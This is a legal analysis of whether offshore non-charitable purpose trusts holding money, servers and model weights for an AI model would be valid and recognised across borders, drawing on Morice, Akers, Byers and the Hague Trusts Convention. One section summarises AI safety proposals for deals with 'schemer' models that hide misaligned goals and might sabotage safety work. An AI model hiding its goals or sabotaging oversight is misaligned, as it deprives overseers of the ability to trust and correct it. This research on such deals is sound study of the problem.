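# Recognition of foreign purpose trusts and firewall statutes, and what they mean for a trust for an AI model

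## What a purpose trust is and why an AI model's trust crosses borders

In a purpose trust, someone holds property for an aim instead of for a person. It is a variant of the ordinary trust, which has three roles. The settlor transfers assets to the trustee, who takes legal title and must use them as the trust's terms require. The beneficiary benefits from the assets and can go to court if the trustee breaks those terms. For example, a grandmother who wants to provide for a child might transfer shares to a bank on trust. The bank becomes the registered owner, but if it keeps the dividends for itself, someone acting for the child can sue to get them back.

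A purpose trust has a settlor and a trustee but no beneficiary. Its terms name an aim, such as keeping a newspaper independent, and the trustee must spend the money on that aim. If the aim is charitable, a public official (in England, the Attorney General) can take the trustee to court. Otherwise someone else has to do so, and most statutes that permit non-charitable purpose trusts provide for an enforcer, whom the settlor or a court appoints to hold the trustee to the terms. Lawyers usually use "purpose trust" to mean the non-charitable kind.

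Purpose trusts matter to people who want to promise money or computing resources to an AI model. A model cannot be a beneficiary because it cannot own anything or sue anyone, but a trustee could hold assets for an aim that the model's wishes help to define. Many countries do not allow purpose trusts, however, and the developer, the trustee and the assets will seldom all be in a single country that does.

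### The beneficiary principle

The English objection goes back to *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804). A will left property to the bishop for whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he most approved. Those words cover more than charity, so the Attorney General had no role. The judge, Sir William Grant, held that outside charity "there must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance", a rule lawyers call the beneficiary principle. The gift failed and the property went to the next of kin. Lord Eldon upheld the result on appeal in 1805.

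O'Hagan and Stein explain in *Purpose Trusts* that the case involves two objections. If nobody has standing to complain, the trustees can simply keep the property. Even if somebody could complain, a court can supervise spending only when it can tell what falls within the purpose, and a trustee with unlimited choice is effectively the owner.

English judges have applied the rule to trusts with respectable aims. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), the assets were shares in the company behind *The Observer*, and the aims included understanding between nations and the integrity of newspapers. Mr Justice Roxburgh held the trusts void. George Bernard Shaw's bequest for a forty-letter alphabet failed in 1957. In 1960 the Court of Appeal struck down a gift to a parish council for "some useful memorial to myself". *Non charitable purpose trusts in the Channel Islands* (Heape, 2008) lists the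 exceptions as anomalies for "horses and dogs, graves and monuments". A trust to further the interests of a named AI model would very probably fail in England on both counts, because the model has no standing and its interests are at least as hard for a judge to define as a useful memorial.

### The statutes that allow purpose trusts

Several offshore jurisdictions have changed the rule by statute. Bermuda did so in 1989, Jersey in 1996 and the Cayman Islands in 1997, and Guernsey then adopted a law modelled closely on Jersey's. All of these statutes provide for a person who can go to court, which was missing in *Morice*, but they differ in ways that would matter to an AI trust.

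In the Channel Islands, a purpose trust is invalid unless its terms provide for an enforcer and for a replacement. The Cayman statute does not invalidate a trust for lacking those provisions. Under that statute, a STAR trust (named after the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law) may be for persons, purposes or both, and the trustee must apply to the court to appoint an enforcer if the post falls vacant. Only enforcers can sue, so even a person whom the trust is meant to benefit has no standing unless he or she is also an enforcer. Subject to the terms of appointment, an enforcer has a beneficiary's rights to bring actions, inspect trust documents and recover property after a breach. O'Hagan and Stein observe that most jurisdictions that have legislated still require a trust's purposes to be certain, with the STAR trust as the exception, and Heape notes that the Cayman statute has a procedure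 for resolving an uncertain purpose. This makes the STAR trust attractive to a settlor who cannot yet say what a model will want.

Enforcement remains the weak point. Reporting an enforcer who does nothing falls mainly to the trustee, and Heape doubts that trustees will do it, just as one would hardly expect a company to dismiss its auditor for failing to act against the company. He suggests rotating enforcers after a fixed period, as many countries do with auditors. The weakness is worse where the purpose concerns a model, because the model may have no memory of the arrangement and no way to check the accounts. A trust for a family business usually has relatives or employees nearby who notice if the money is misused.

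Purpose trusts are no longer only an offshore product. Scotland introduced a codified scheme for them in the Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024. *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales* (Brown and Iwobi, 2025) treats that scheme as a possible model for English reform, but England's reform project is on hold. A law reform committee in Singapore recommended legislation in 2021, and Hong Kong's Law Society did so in 2022, but Brown and Iwobi found that neither place had acted. Anthropic, an AI developer, already has a purpose trust under Delaware law, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust holds a special class of the company's shares that carry the power to elect directors. It exists to influence how humans run the company and does not hold assets for a model.

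### Whether the principle is only about enforcement

If the beneficiary principle existed only to make sure that somebody could sue, a statute that creates an enforcer also satisfies it. Crawford (2026) makes the historical half of that argument in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*. She argues that the principle was an institution for enforcement, never a unified theory of what trusts are for, and that purpose trusts spread because the classical rule had real limitations. Her examples include trusts for pets, for cryopreserved remains and, as the limiting case, for the perpetual upkeep of AI companions. She thinks the law most likely already permits trusts for AI companions.

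Crawford thinks purpose trusts can do harm because they displace people who would have held rights, leave trustees with a great deal of discretion and raise questions about who gets to tie up wealth. She would reclassify and rename them, and subject them to stricter fiduciary duties (the trustee's duties of loyalty and care), more oversight, time limits and caps on how much property a settlor may dedicate. Alexandra Braun, a critic of the Scottish reform whom Brown and Iwobi discuss at length, similarly worries that a purpose trust can create a fund that nobody owns, beyond the reach of both the settlor's and the trustee's creditors.

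Other lawyers treat the principle as more fundamental. Lionel Smith describes it as part of the mandatory core of trust law, and some see the defect in a purpose trust as the lack of any owner in equity, meaning anyone for whose benefit the trustee holds the property. O'Hagan and Stein have a good answer to the ownership objection. In *McPhail v Doulton*, the House of Lords accepted that people who might receive something at the trustee's discretion can enforce a trust although none of them owns a share of it. The disagreement still matters abroad, because a judge who sees only a problem of enforcement has little reason to object to a Cayman trust with an active enforcer, while one who thinks a trust must have a beneficiary will object however active the enforcer is.

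### Why anyone wants such a trust for an AI model

The demand for a trust for an AI model comes from a proposal in AI safety research to make deals with models. Some researchers fear that a model may be a "schemer", one that pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides this. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers a model that is too weak to have a good chance of seizing power but able to sabotage safety work. Such a model might accept payment for revealing its misalignment, reporting security holes or doing honest research. The paper illustrates the gains with made-up odds. If the model sabotages, humans keep control with a probability of 50%, the model wins with 1% and some later AI wins with 49%. If it cooperates, the humans' chance rises to 90%, the later AI's falls to 10%, and the model gives up only its 1%. Cooperation therefore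 produces large gains to share, provided that the model believes it will receive its part.

The main obstacle to a deal between a developer and an AI model is getting the model to believe that the developer will pay. AIs are not legal persons and cannot enforce a contract, so the developer could take the model's help and keep the money. Stastny and two colleagues therefore suggest a foundation whose trustees represent the interests of the models that make deals. The developer would donate a sum earmarked for one model, and the trustees and the model would decide how to use it. They might buy computing power for the model to reflect on its values, or give to a cause it favours. Most of the money would stay invested until people can later judge whether the model kept its side of the deal. The model would then mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the company that trained it. The three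 expect that it would be "pretty hard" to bind the trustees by law, and would choose people who care about the mission.

A week later, Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, proposed a scheme that relies on law even less, crediting its core to Professor Gabriel Weil. The developer signs separate contracts with several people whom the model trusts. Each person undertakes to recommend publicly that AIs work for the developer. In exchange, the developer must pay them if the model proves compliant and its spending plans acceptable. Each person also promises the model to spend the money as it asks, but courts would enforce only the contract with the developer. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) compares this to an authorised unit trust, a pooled investment fund, but the comparison is weak because investors in a unit trust can sue and the model cannot. The scheme's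 weak point, as a commenter on Nardo's post noted, is that the recipients would be tempted to keep the money.

A purpose trust falls between the two designs and partly counters that temptation, because the trustee has a legal duty that the enforcer can go to court to uphold. Nardo ranks the proposals on a similar scale, from legal rights for AIs at one end to personal promises at the other, with the foundation about halfway, and suggests using whichever the models find most convincing. Nardo has moved towards the view that most of the credibility will come from particular humans who keep promises, and less from any legal mechanism.

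Work from 2026 is more sceptical of long-term funds. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* identifies an "AI-specific fear of expropriation". Even a model that has money in an account and the login details should doubt what the money is worth, because people may feel little need to defend an AI's property. A trust fund has the same problem if the model expects never to be able to collect the money. The post favours short-term payments that the model can verify and nobody can take back. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic have already tried something similar on a small scale. They offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, with donations of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, and then paid. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, but offering money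 changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to raise the objection with Fish directly.

A trust is useful only when payment has to wait, since an immediate donation can be made without one. Payment under the deals that Stastny and colleagues have in mind could be decades away, and Crawford's time limits and caps would constrain a trust that lasted that long.

Other writers have proposed different legal arrangements for AIs. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts and hold property, as corporations do. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", an entity that humans own and AIs run. Delaware's Secretary of State and the company Norm Ai have proposed a legal entity for AI agents, which Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez presented in July in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026). These are proposals, whereas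 a developer can set up a purpose trust under existing law, though some people think no one should. Stephen Fowler, commenting on Nardo's post, objected that it is not in humanity's interest for prominent researchers to feel bound to a non-human entity, and suspected that any major government would find the idea unpalatable.

### Four questions that people confuse

Any of these arrangements is likely to cross borders. The developer may be American and the trustee a Cayman company, with the money in a London bank and the computers somewhere else. Shlegeris, replying to Nardo, conceded that the United States might not be the best place for the foundation, and wanted legal recourse in case its trustees betray their mission. Nardo expects models to spread their agreements across people in several countries, including Australia, Britain and China. With each added country, another court may have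 to decide what the trust is.

If a Cayman trustee keeps part of an AI model's fund in a London account, and a creditor of the developer argues that the trust is void, four separate questions arise.

1. *Which court may hear the dispute?* An English court might, because the account is there or because the trustee does business in England. A Cayman court might too.
2. *Which law governs the trust?* Hearing the case in London does not make English law apply. If the settlor chose Cayman law and the English court accepts the choice, Cayman law decides whether the trust is valid.
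3. *Does England recognise the trust?* Recognition means accepting that the trust exists and has effects in England, for instance that the trustee's personal creditors cannot take the money. A court can agree that Cayman law governs and still refuse this.
4. *Can a judgment from one country be enforced in the other?* A Cayman ruling that the trust is valid does not automatically bind a London bank, and an English order to pay the creditor does not automatically bind a Cayman trustee.

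The 1985 Hague Trusts Convention deals with the second and third questions and leaves the other two to different rules. Under a firewall statute, a trust's home jurisdiction applies its own law and refuses to give effect to conflicting foreign laws and judgments. The statute binds only the home courts. A lawyer who assures a developer that a Cayman trust is "protected" may therefore be right about the Cayman court, but the Cayman statute does not bind a court in London.

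### Three ways a country can lack purpose trusts

The third question is the hardest to answer from a list of countries, because "does not recognise purpose trusts" describes at least three situations.

Germany has no trust in its domestic law and has not joined the Convention. A German judge has to fit a foreign trust into some local legal category, and the enforcer is only a small part of what has to fit. The judge may see the trustee as an ordinary owner.

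England, Singapore and Hong Kong have trusts, but not private purpose trusts. Their judges understand split ownership and a trustee's duties, but may still object to a trust with no beneficiary. The argument over what the beneficiary principle is for could then affect what happens to the trust's money.

Switzerland and Italy have no general trust statute, but they have joined the Convention and recognise foreign trusts under it. An ordinary family trust can therefore be safer there than their domestic law suggests. They may not extend the same recognition to a trust without beneficiaries, because the Convention lets a country treat a category of trust it lacks differently from trusts in general.

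The divide between common-law and civil-law countries is a poor guide to which countries accept purpose trusts. Quebec has a civil code in the French tradition, yet Article 1260, which Brown and Iwobi cite, defines a trust as property that a settlor sets apart for a particular purpose. England, where the trust began, voids most private purpose trusts made under its own law. Whether it must also refuse to recognize one made under Cayman law is a separate question, and Heape described the recognition of offshore purpose trusts onshore as unresolved.

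## Where servers, computing credits and model weights are located in law

Whether a foreign court recognises a trust matters only for assets that the trustee owns. For most assets, the law of the asset's location (the *lex situs*) determines ownership, rather than the law governing the trust, so one trust deed can depend on the property law of several countries.

Suppose a California developer settles a Cayman STAR trust with a Cayman trustee and puts in US$20 million. The trust holds $8 million at a Cayman bank, $7 million of servers in Germany, $3 million of servers in England and $2 million of prepaid computing credit under a New York-law contract. The German servers also hold a copy of the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). The trustee values this copy at zero in its accounts.

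| Asset | Value | Where the law places it | What makes the trustee its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | $8m | Cayman Islands | Payment into an account in the trustee's name |
| Servers in Germany | $7m | Germany | Agreement to pass ownership, plus delivery or a substitute that German law accepts |
| Servers in England | $3m | England | For a gift, delivery or a deed |
| Computing credit | $2m | Uncertain, but New York law governs the contract | A transfer that the contract allows, or a new contract with the trustee |
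| Copy of the weights | Nil | The disks are in Germany; any copyright exists country by country | Ownership of the disks, plus a licence from the developer |

Servers are physical objects, so the law of the place where they are at the time of a transfer determines whether ownership passes. Moving them afterwards does not undo the transfer, but it exposes them to another country's rules. In *Winkworth v Christie Manson and Woods* (1980), a thief took works of art from a house in England, and a buyer in Italy later acquired them and sent them back to London for auction. The English court held that Italian law determined whether the buyer had become the owner. A trustee that ships a rack of servers from England to Germany likewise keeps its title, but German law governs any sale made while the rack is there. If the trust only rents the servers, it has a contract right and their location matters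 much less.

A bank deposit is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and the law generally places it where the bank keeps the account. When the developer funds the trust, the developer's bank reduces what it owes the developer, and the Cayman bank then owes the trustee $8 million. This deposit is the trust's largest asset and the easiest to defend, because Cayman law governs both the deposit and the trust.

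The computing credit is also a claim against a company, but for server time rather than money. The law of the contract matters more than the claim's location, because it normally decides whether the developer may transfer the claim and whether the provider must honour the transfer. Many service contracts forbid transfer without the provider's consent. If the developer does not ask for consent, the trustee may have nothing it can enforce against the provider. It is simpler for the trustee to buy the credit directly with trust money, though it would still have only an unsecured claim if the provider went bankrupt.

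The example trust holds no company shares, but the location of shares matters because a trustee may prefer to own servers through a company. In *Akers and others v Samba Financial Group*, Lord Mance (2017) of the UK Supreme Court treated shares, and any beneficiary's interest in them, as located where the company is incorporated or keeps its share register.

Different laws also apply to the people involved and to what they do. The law of the developer's place of incorporation determines whether its directors had power to give the assets away. Cayman law, as the trust's governing law, determines whether the trust is valid, what the trustee must do and who may replace it. If the trustee later sells a German server, Cayman law determines whether it was allowed to sell and German law determines whether the buyer became the owner, so a sale in breach of trust can still transfer ownership.

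### Whether the weights are property at all

A copy of model weights involves at least three things that lawyers treat separately. The disks are physical objects that belong to whoever owns the servers. There may also be intellectual property in the weights. The third candidate is the data itself, apart from any disk or copyright.

Copyright is the least certain of these, because an automated training process sets the weights and many countries' laws require a human author. If copyright exists, it exists separately in each country. Germany does not allow an outright sale of copyright, so the developer could grant the trustee only rights of use there. Trade secret law suits weights that a developer keeps confidential better, but it protects them only while they stay secret, and English courts have generally declined to treat confidential information as property. Under either regime, a trustee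 could own every disk in the German data centre and still need the developer's permission to run the model. A trust meant to preserve a model therefore needs a licence that the developer cannot later withdraw.

English law used to divide personal property into things in possession, which are tangible, and things in action, such as debts, which a person can claim only by suing. Digital assets fitted neither class well. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since 2 December 2025 in England and Wales and in Northern Ireland, provides that a thing is not prevented from being the object of personal property rights "merely because" it falls outside both classes. This removes one objection to treating model weights as property, but courts must still decide whether a particular digital thing qualifies.

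Model weights would probably not qualify as property under English law. *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists exclusive control and rivalrousness among the characteristics by which English law has traditionally identified property. A thing is rivalrous if one person's use of it prevents another's. Bitcoin is rivalrous because a holder who sends a coin no longer has it. But if the developer sends the weights to the trustee, both have them, and if a thief copies the file, the trustee still has it.

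The digital asset principles of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model private law, lead to a similar result. Dechert's *UNIDROIT adopts Principles On Digital Assets And Private Law* explains that they define a digital asset as an electronic record "capable of being subject to control" and exclude intellectual property. A weights file is an electronic record, but control means roughly an exclusive ability to take most of the benefit of the record, to keep others from it and to transfer that ability. The trustee does not have this ability while the developer keeps its own copy. If the only surviving copy were encrypted with a key that only the trustee held, the trustee would be closer to having control, and a court might be more willing to protect that copy. German law would be less flexible because it limits ownership in the ordinary sense to physical objects.

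The nil value in the accounts is therefore defensible, though it may badly understate how much the copy matters to the trust's purpose. If someone copies the weights, the trustee's realistic claims are for breach of confidence or copyright infringement. A claim for the return of stolen trust property would achieve little, because the trustee never lost the file.

### A trust deed does not move the assets

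The Hague Trusts Convention does not fill these gaps. Article 4, in the schedule to the United Kingdom's *Recognition of Trusts Act* (1987), excludes "preliminary issues" about the validity of wills and of other acts that transfer assets to the trustee. The In-House Lawyer's *The Court of Appeal lifts stay on liquidators’ claim to recover shares* calls these "rocket-launching" issues, with the trust as the rocket. The Convention applies to the trust after launch, but some other law has to determine whether the will or transfer that launched it was valid.

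Suppose the developer signs a flawless Cayman deed listing the German servers by serial number, but nobody completes the steps German law requires to transfer ownership. The developer still owns the servers. If it goes bankrupt a year later, its creditors can claim $7 million of equipment that everyone had thought was in trust. A treaty on recognising trusts would not help, because no trust of those servers ever existed. The rest of the fund is unaffected.

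Judges disagree about how much Article 4 excludes. A settlor can also create a trust without a transfer, by declaring that he or she now holds property as trustee. The Court of Appeal held in *Akers* in 2014 that Article 4 does not apply to such a declaration. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers XXIV Old Buildings, the court's view was that the law of the place where the shares in that case were located governed the owner's general power to transfer them, while the trust's governing law (subject to other articles) governed the power to create an interest by declaration.

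Lord Hodge had taken a wider view of Article 4 in Scotland in 2012, after Rangers Football Club went into administration. Two English partnerships, together called Ticketus, had paid the club large sums for season tickets covering several future years. Lord Hodge had to decide whether Ticketus had more than a personal claim. He treated this as a preliminary issue outside the Convention, so he applied Scots law, the law of the place where the seats were. Under Scots law, there could be no trust over tickets that did not yet exist. Lord Mance later called this approach to Article 4 "open to question", at least from an English perspective, but did not finally decide how far the article extends.

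Prepaid computing resembles a season ticket, since the buyer pays now for hours on a machine that may not have been built. But the STAR trustee would claim a trust over the contract right, which exists from the day of signing, not over the future hours or the provider's machines. A trust deed that described its asset as "10 million hours of computing" would needlessly raise the Rangers problem.

### *Akers*: a Cayman trust over Saudi shares

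The leading English litigation on trusts over assets in a country without trusts concerned Maan Al-Sanea, a Saudi citizen and resident. He was the registered owner of shares in five Saudi banks, worth about $318 million. In six transactions between 2002 and 2008, he agreed or declared that he held the shares for Saad Investments Company Limited (SICL), a Cayman company. The first two agreements left the shares in his name expressly to comply with Saudi legal requirements. Cayman law governed the trusts. All sides accepted that Saudi law did not recognise trusts or any division between legal ownership and a beneficiary's interest.

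The winding up of SICL began in the Cayman Islands on 30 July 2009. On 16 September Al-Sanea transferred all the shares to Samba Financial Group, one of the five banks, to pay off his own debts.

SICL's liquidators sued Samba in London under section 127 of the Insolvency Act 1986, which voids any "disposition of the company's property" made after a winding up has begun, unless the court orders otherwise. Samba replied that Saudi law governed title to Saudi shares and did not recognise trusts. It argued that SICL had therefore never had an interest in the shares for Al-Sanea to dispose of. The High Court halted the claim, the Court of Appeal revived it, and in February 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously found for Samba.

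It did so without accepting that the trusts were ineffective. Mance held that in English law a trust can exist, and be enforceable, over assets in a country that does not recognise trusts in any form. English courts have long enforced trusts by giving orders to the trustee personally, and the trustee's duties do not depend on how local law describes the property. Al-Sanea could not have told SICL that the shares were his own, and if he had gone bankrupt in the United Kingdom or the Cayman Islands, his creditors could not have taken the shares.

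Two of the earlier cases in the judgment show why judges prefer this result. In *Lightning v Lightning Electrical Contractors* (1998), Mr Lightning had provided the money for an English company to buy land in Scotland, where the law did not recognise his kind of interest. He still obtained a declaration that the company held the land or its proceeds on trust for him. Lord Justice Millett thought any other rule absurd, because someone buying property for another person could change the legal consequences by choosing where to buy. *Luxe Holding v Midland Resources* (2010) involved the sale of shares in 20 companies, 17 of them Russian or Ukrainian. If location had decided the matter, one contract would have given the buyer an interest in three of the companies and none in the other 17. The example trust would be divided in the same way if the trustee's duties varied from one data centre to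 the next.

The liquidators lost on the meaning of "disposition". Al-Sanea had transferred legal title, which was all he had. SICL's interest either survived the transfer or ended under Saudi law, and in neither case had he passed it to Samba. Lord Neuberger found this harder than his colleagues did, because "disposed of" can naturally describe destroying something and section 127 exists to keep a failed company's property together for its creditors. But he thought it unfair to undo a purchase by someone who could not have known about the company's interest. Lord Sumption said any claim against Samba fell under the law on people who receive trust property with notice of the trust, and at that stage the liquidators had not alleged notice.

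The judgment did not decide what happened to SICL's interest. Lord Mance read the last sentence of Article 11(d), which deals with third parties holding trust assets, as referring the question to Saudi law. He noted that a Saudi institution called *amaana*, which nobody had explored in evidence, might be relevant. Lord Sumption read the same sentence as referring the question to Cayman law.

### *Byers*: when a buyer who knows about the trust still wins

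The liquidators brought a new claim, for knowing receipt, in May 2017. Newey, Asplin and Popplewell (2022) explain in *Byers v The Saudi National Bank* that the defendant to such a claim must have received trust property for its own benefit and known enough to make it unconscionable to keep that benefit, but need not have been dishonest.

Samba had disobeyed an order to disclose documents, so the judge barred it from contesting most of the case. The courts therefore had to assume that Samba knew Al-Sanea held the shares on trust for SICL, and that it recklessly failed to make the inquiries an honest and reasonable bank would have made. Apart from the value of the shares, the parties still disputed the effect of Saudi law and whether it defeated the knowing receipt claim.

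English courts treat foreign law as a matter of fact, and each side calls experts. After hearing them, Mr Justice Fancourt found that Samba's registration as owner had extinguished SICL's interest, regardless of what Samba knew. The Court of Appeal let that finding stand. According to the Wills & Trusts Law Reports summary, *Byers & ors v The Saudi National Bank* (2022), the court considered the trial judge better placed to weigh evidence about Islamic legal concepts, Arabic texts and the practice of the Saudi capital markets. A dispute over the German servers would likewise depend partly on which expert in German property law an English judge believed.

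That left the English law of knowing receipt. In *Byers and others v Saudi National Bank* (December 2023), all five UK Supreme Court justices ruled for the bank, whose business had by then passed to Saudi National Bank. The official summary sets out an argument about innocent purchasers. Someone who pays for trust property in good faith, without notice of the breach, takes it free of the beneficiary's interest. That interest does not revive even if the purchaser later learns of the breach or sells to someone who knew of it, and the second buyer is not liable for knowing receipt.

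So the claim cannot rest on knowledge alone. The claimant must also have had an interest in the property that still existed when the defendant received it, and Saudi law had ended SICL's interest at the moment of transfer. The justices thought it illogical to hold that Samba owned the shares outright but owed SICL their value for having received them.

In principle, a claimant can still sue a person who dishonestly helped a trustee commit a breach, even if that person never received trust property. The Supreme Court distinguished this liability from knowing receipt, but the liquidators had not alleged dishonesty. SICL also kept its personal claim against Al-Sanea, though it may have been worth little.

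### What carries over to servers on a purpose trust

In both cases a company owned the beneficial interest, but nobody owns one in the example trust. The consequences of this difference depend on whom the enforcer wants to sue.

The reasoning in *Akers* applies well to claims against the trustee. Lord Sumption distinguished a beneficiary's personal right to have the trustee carry out the trust from the beneficiary's proprietary right in the assets, and said that neither depends on the other. If the trustee rented out the German servers and kept the income, the enforcer could sue in the Cayman Islands, and the court could order the trustee to stop and pay the money back, even if the trustee were the absolute owner under German law. A court will be reluctant to order something that local law forbids or makes impossible, but German law would not prevent the trustee from complying with this order.

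*Byers* weakens the claim against a buyer of the German servers, as it would for any trust. If the trustee wrongly sold all $7 million of them to a buyer who knew about the trust, and German law made the buyer full owner despite that knowledge, an English court would probably reject a claim for knowing receipt. The enforcer could still pursue the trustee, and could claim the sale price if the trustee had kept it. The court would need evidence of whether German law protects such a buyer, since the Saudi rule in *Byers* does not settle that.

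The English servers raise a problem that neither case had to address. English law, as the law of their location, does not automatically protect a buyer who knows of a breach of trust. But a buyer who had paid $3 million for the servers could rely on *Byers* to argue that a claim for knowing receipt needs a continuing equitable interest, and that a purpose trust never had one. If that argument succeeded, anyone could knowingly buy a purpose trust's English assets from a dishonest trustee without facing such a claim.

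English judges are unlikely to accept this in full. A charity's property often has no individual equitable owner either, yet English law does not let people knowingly take it and keep it. Lord Mance's judgment also gives purpose trusts some support. He read the Convention as requiring, at a minimum, a separate fund, which need not involve equitable ownership as English lawyers understand it. He also quoted Daniel Clarry's description of "fiduciary ownership", in which someone holds title to property designated for a legally protected purpose, much as a STAR trustee does.

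The answer may depend on a disagreement in *Byers*. Lord Briggs treated knowing receipt as ancillary to a claim for the property itself, whereas Lord Burrows treated it as a wrong based on the claimant's continuing proprietary interest. According to WTLR's *Byers & ors v Saudi National Bank* (2024), the other four justices declined to adopt Lord Burrows's classification and left the question for another case. Gregson and Pilkington (2024), in *Byers v Saudi National Bank*, prefer Lord Briggs's approach and argue that the two approaches could produce different results in future.

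A purpose trust could be such a case. On Lord Briggs's approach, the enforcer could argue that a personal claim follows from its right under the Cayman statute to recover trust property. Lord Burrows's approach is harder for the enforcer, who has a right to sue but no interest of its own in the servers. Even on Lord Briggs's approach, an English court would have to give effect to a Cayman remedy against a buyer who never agreed to Cayman law. The trustee can avoid some of this uncertainty by keeping money in the Cayman account and buying servers only when it needs them.

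## Choosing a governing law that allows purpose trusts

Even if the developer transfers every asset correctly, the trust has to be valid under some country's law. Courts in countries that have joined the Hague Trusts Convention use the same rules to decide which law applies, and those rules favour the settlor's choice. For the example trust, one sentence in the deed choosing Cayman law is normally enough, but if the deed chose English law by mistake, the trust could lose its whole fund.

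### Which trusts the Convention covers

Article 2 applies when a settlor has placed assets under a trustee's control "for the benefit of a beneficiary or for a specified purpose". The assets must form a fund separate from the trustee's own property. Title must be in the name of the trustee or someone acting for the trustee. The trustee must have the power and the duty to manage the assets under the trust's terms, and must be accountable for doing so. The example trust meets these conditions, with its trustee accountable to the enforcer.

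According to Alfred von Overbeck's official report on the negotiations, the negotiators added the words about purposes mainly for charitable trusts. The report appears in the Luxembourg Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention de La Haye* (2000), the bill to approve the treaty. Bermuda's purpose trust statute was still four years away. But the text does not limit purposes to charity, so a judge who did would be adding a restriction. The negotiators also refused to exclude other kinds of trust. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, asked them to leave out business trusts and trusts that secure debts. They shared its worries about third parties but preferred to deal with abuse through the treaty's safeguards.

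The word "specified" is a bigger risk for an AI trust. The equally authentic French text uses *un but déterminé*, a definite purpose. Cayman law allows uncertain purposes, so a STAR trust "for whatever the model turns out to want" might be valid there and still arguably fall outside Article 2. The deed can avoid this argument by naming a definite aim, such as buying computing time for the model to reflect on its values, and leaving the trustee to decide only how to pursue it.

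Article 3 limits the Convention to trusts created voluntarily and evidenced in writing. A signed deed easily satisfies this. The Convention does not cover trusts created by a court unless a country has extended it to them, but von Overbeck explains that a voluntary trust is still voluntary if a court later appoints a trustee or varies the terms. The same should be true when a Cayman court appoints a new enforcer.

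### What the 2026 Note adds

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), the intergovernmental organisation that produced the treaty, spent five years studying which other arrangements Article 2 covers. It published the results in its *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026), as guidance that does not bind courts. The Note relies on a distinction from von Overbeck's report, under which the Convention covers arrangements with the structure of a trust but not those that only serve the same function.

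The separation of the trust's assets from the trustee's own is the structure that matters. Like Lord Mance in *Akers*, the HCCH does not think the Convention requires equitable ownership. The aim was to accommodate civil-law countries, but purpose trusts benefit just as much.

A foundation with its own legal personality doesn't meet Article 2, which requires a trustee to hold the assets, because it owns its assets itself, as a company does. HCCH therefore puts Austria's private foundation outside the Convention. HCCH's *1985 Trusts Convention* (2026) records that at the first meeting of the working group that reviewed the Note, some members thought legislators had designed certain foundations to fit Article 2. In October 2025 the group agreed to exclude any foundation with legal personality and to assess the rest case by case. A developer that adopted the foundation Stastny and colleagues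 proposed would probably have to rely on other rules to have it recognised abroad.

The working group examined contracts, institutions with legal personality, foundations and waqfs (Islamic endowments) in detail, but not non-charitable purpose trusts. The country tables annexed to the Note are more helpful. Bahrain's statute allows a trust for "any valid Charitable or Non-Charitable Purpose", and HCCH lists the Bahraini trust as one that may meet Article 2, without objecting to that wording. HCCH also lists the Quebec trust as one that may meet Article 2. Nobody has a property right in a Quebec trust's assets, but the title documents are in the trustee's name. Waqf property in Jordan has no owner either, but HCCH thinks a Jordanian waqf diverges from Article 2 because title is not in the name of a trustee or someone acting for one. So a fund without an owner can qualify if a trustee holds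 title to it. A court might give these classifications little weight, because HCCH warns that they are not conclusive, and its own staff researched the Bahraini entry because Bahrain is not a member.

### If the deed chooses Cayman law

Under Article 6, the law the settlor chooses governs the trust. The choice can be express or implied, but an implied choice must come from the terms of the deed or other written evidence of the trust. Courts may use the surrounding circumstances only to interpret those terms.

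The chosen law needs no connection with the trust. Greece's delegation proposed letting judges disregard a choice with no real link, but von Overbeck reports that the conference rejected this by a clear majority. The conference also declined to require that the trust be international. A California developer could therefore choose Cayman law even if the trustee and all the assets were in London, although courts would have more room under later articles to refuse to recognise a trust with so few Cayman connections.

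Article 6 requires only that the chosen law provide for trusts and for the "category of trust involved". Cayman law does both, so an English, Swiss or Italian judge would apply it to decide whether the example trust is valid. The rule in *Morice* would not apply at this stage.

A law that provides for purpose trusts may still not allow a particular one. Suppose the developer chose Jersey law but forgot to provide for an enforcer. The choice would be effective because Jersey law has purpose trusts, but the trust would be invalid under Jersey's rules. A court applying the Convention would not then turn to a more permissive law.

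### If the deed chooses English law by mistake

Suppose a lawyer copies the governing-law clause from an English family trust into a deed that otherwise meets the requirements of the Cayman statute. If English law lacks this category of trust, Article 6 makes the choice ineffective, and the court looks for the law most closely connected to the trust under Article 7. An Israeli proposal led to this fallback. Under the preliminary draft, such a choice would have taken the trust outside the Convention immediately.

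English law may have the category. Besides charitable trusts and the old exceptions, it allows the kind of trust in *Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969), where the court upheld a trust of a sports ground for a company's employees. Morris's *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On* describes a consensus that this is another permissible kind of non-charitable purpose trust. If a judge defined the category as purpose trusts in general, English law would have it, so the choice of English law would stand and the trust would very probably be void.

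A narrower definition of the category is more convincing. Von Overbeck describes it as the kind of trust the settlor wanted to create. This settlor wanted a trust for an AI model, with an enforcer and no human beneficiaries, and English law has no trust of that kind. The trustee would, oddly, have to argue that English law offers nothing close to its trust.

If that argument succeeds, Article 7 lists four factors for the court to consider.

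| Factor | In the example trust | Country it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Place of administration that the settlor designated | The Cayman Islands, if the deed says so | Cayman Islands |
| Location of the assets | $8m in the Cayman Islands, $7m in Germany, $3m in England, $2m uncertain | Cayman Islands, narrowly |
| Trustee's residence or place of business | The Cayman Islands | Cayman Islands |
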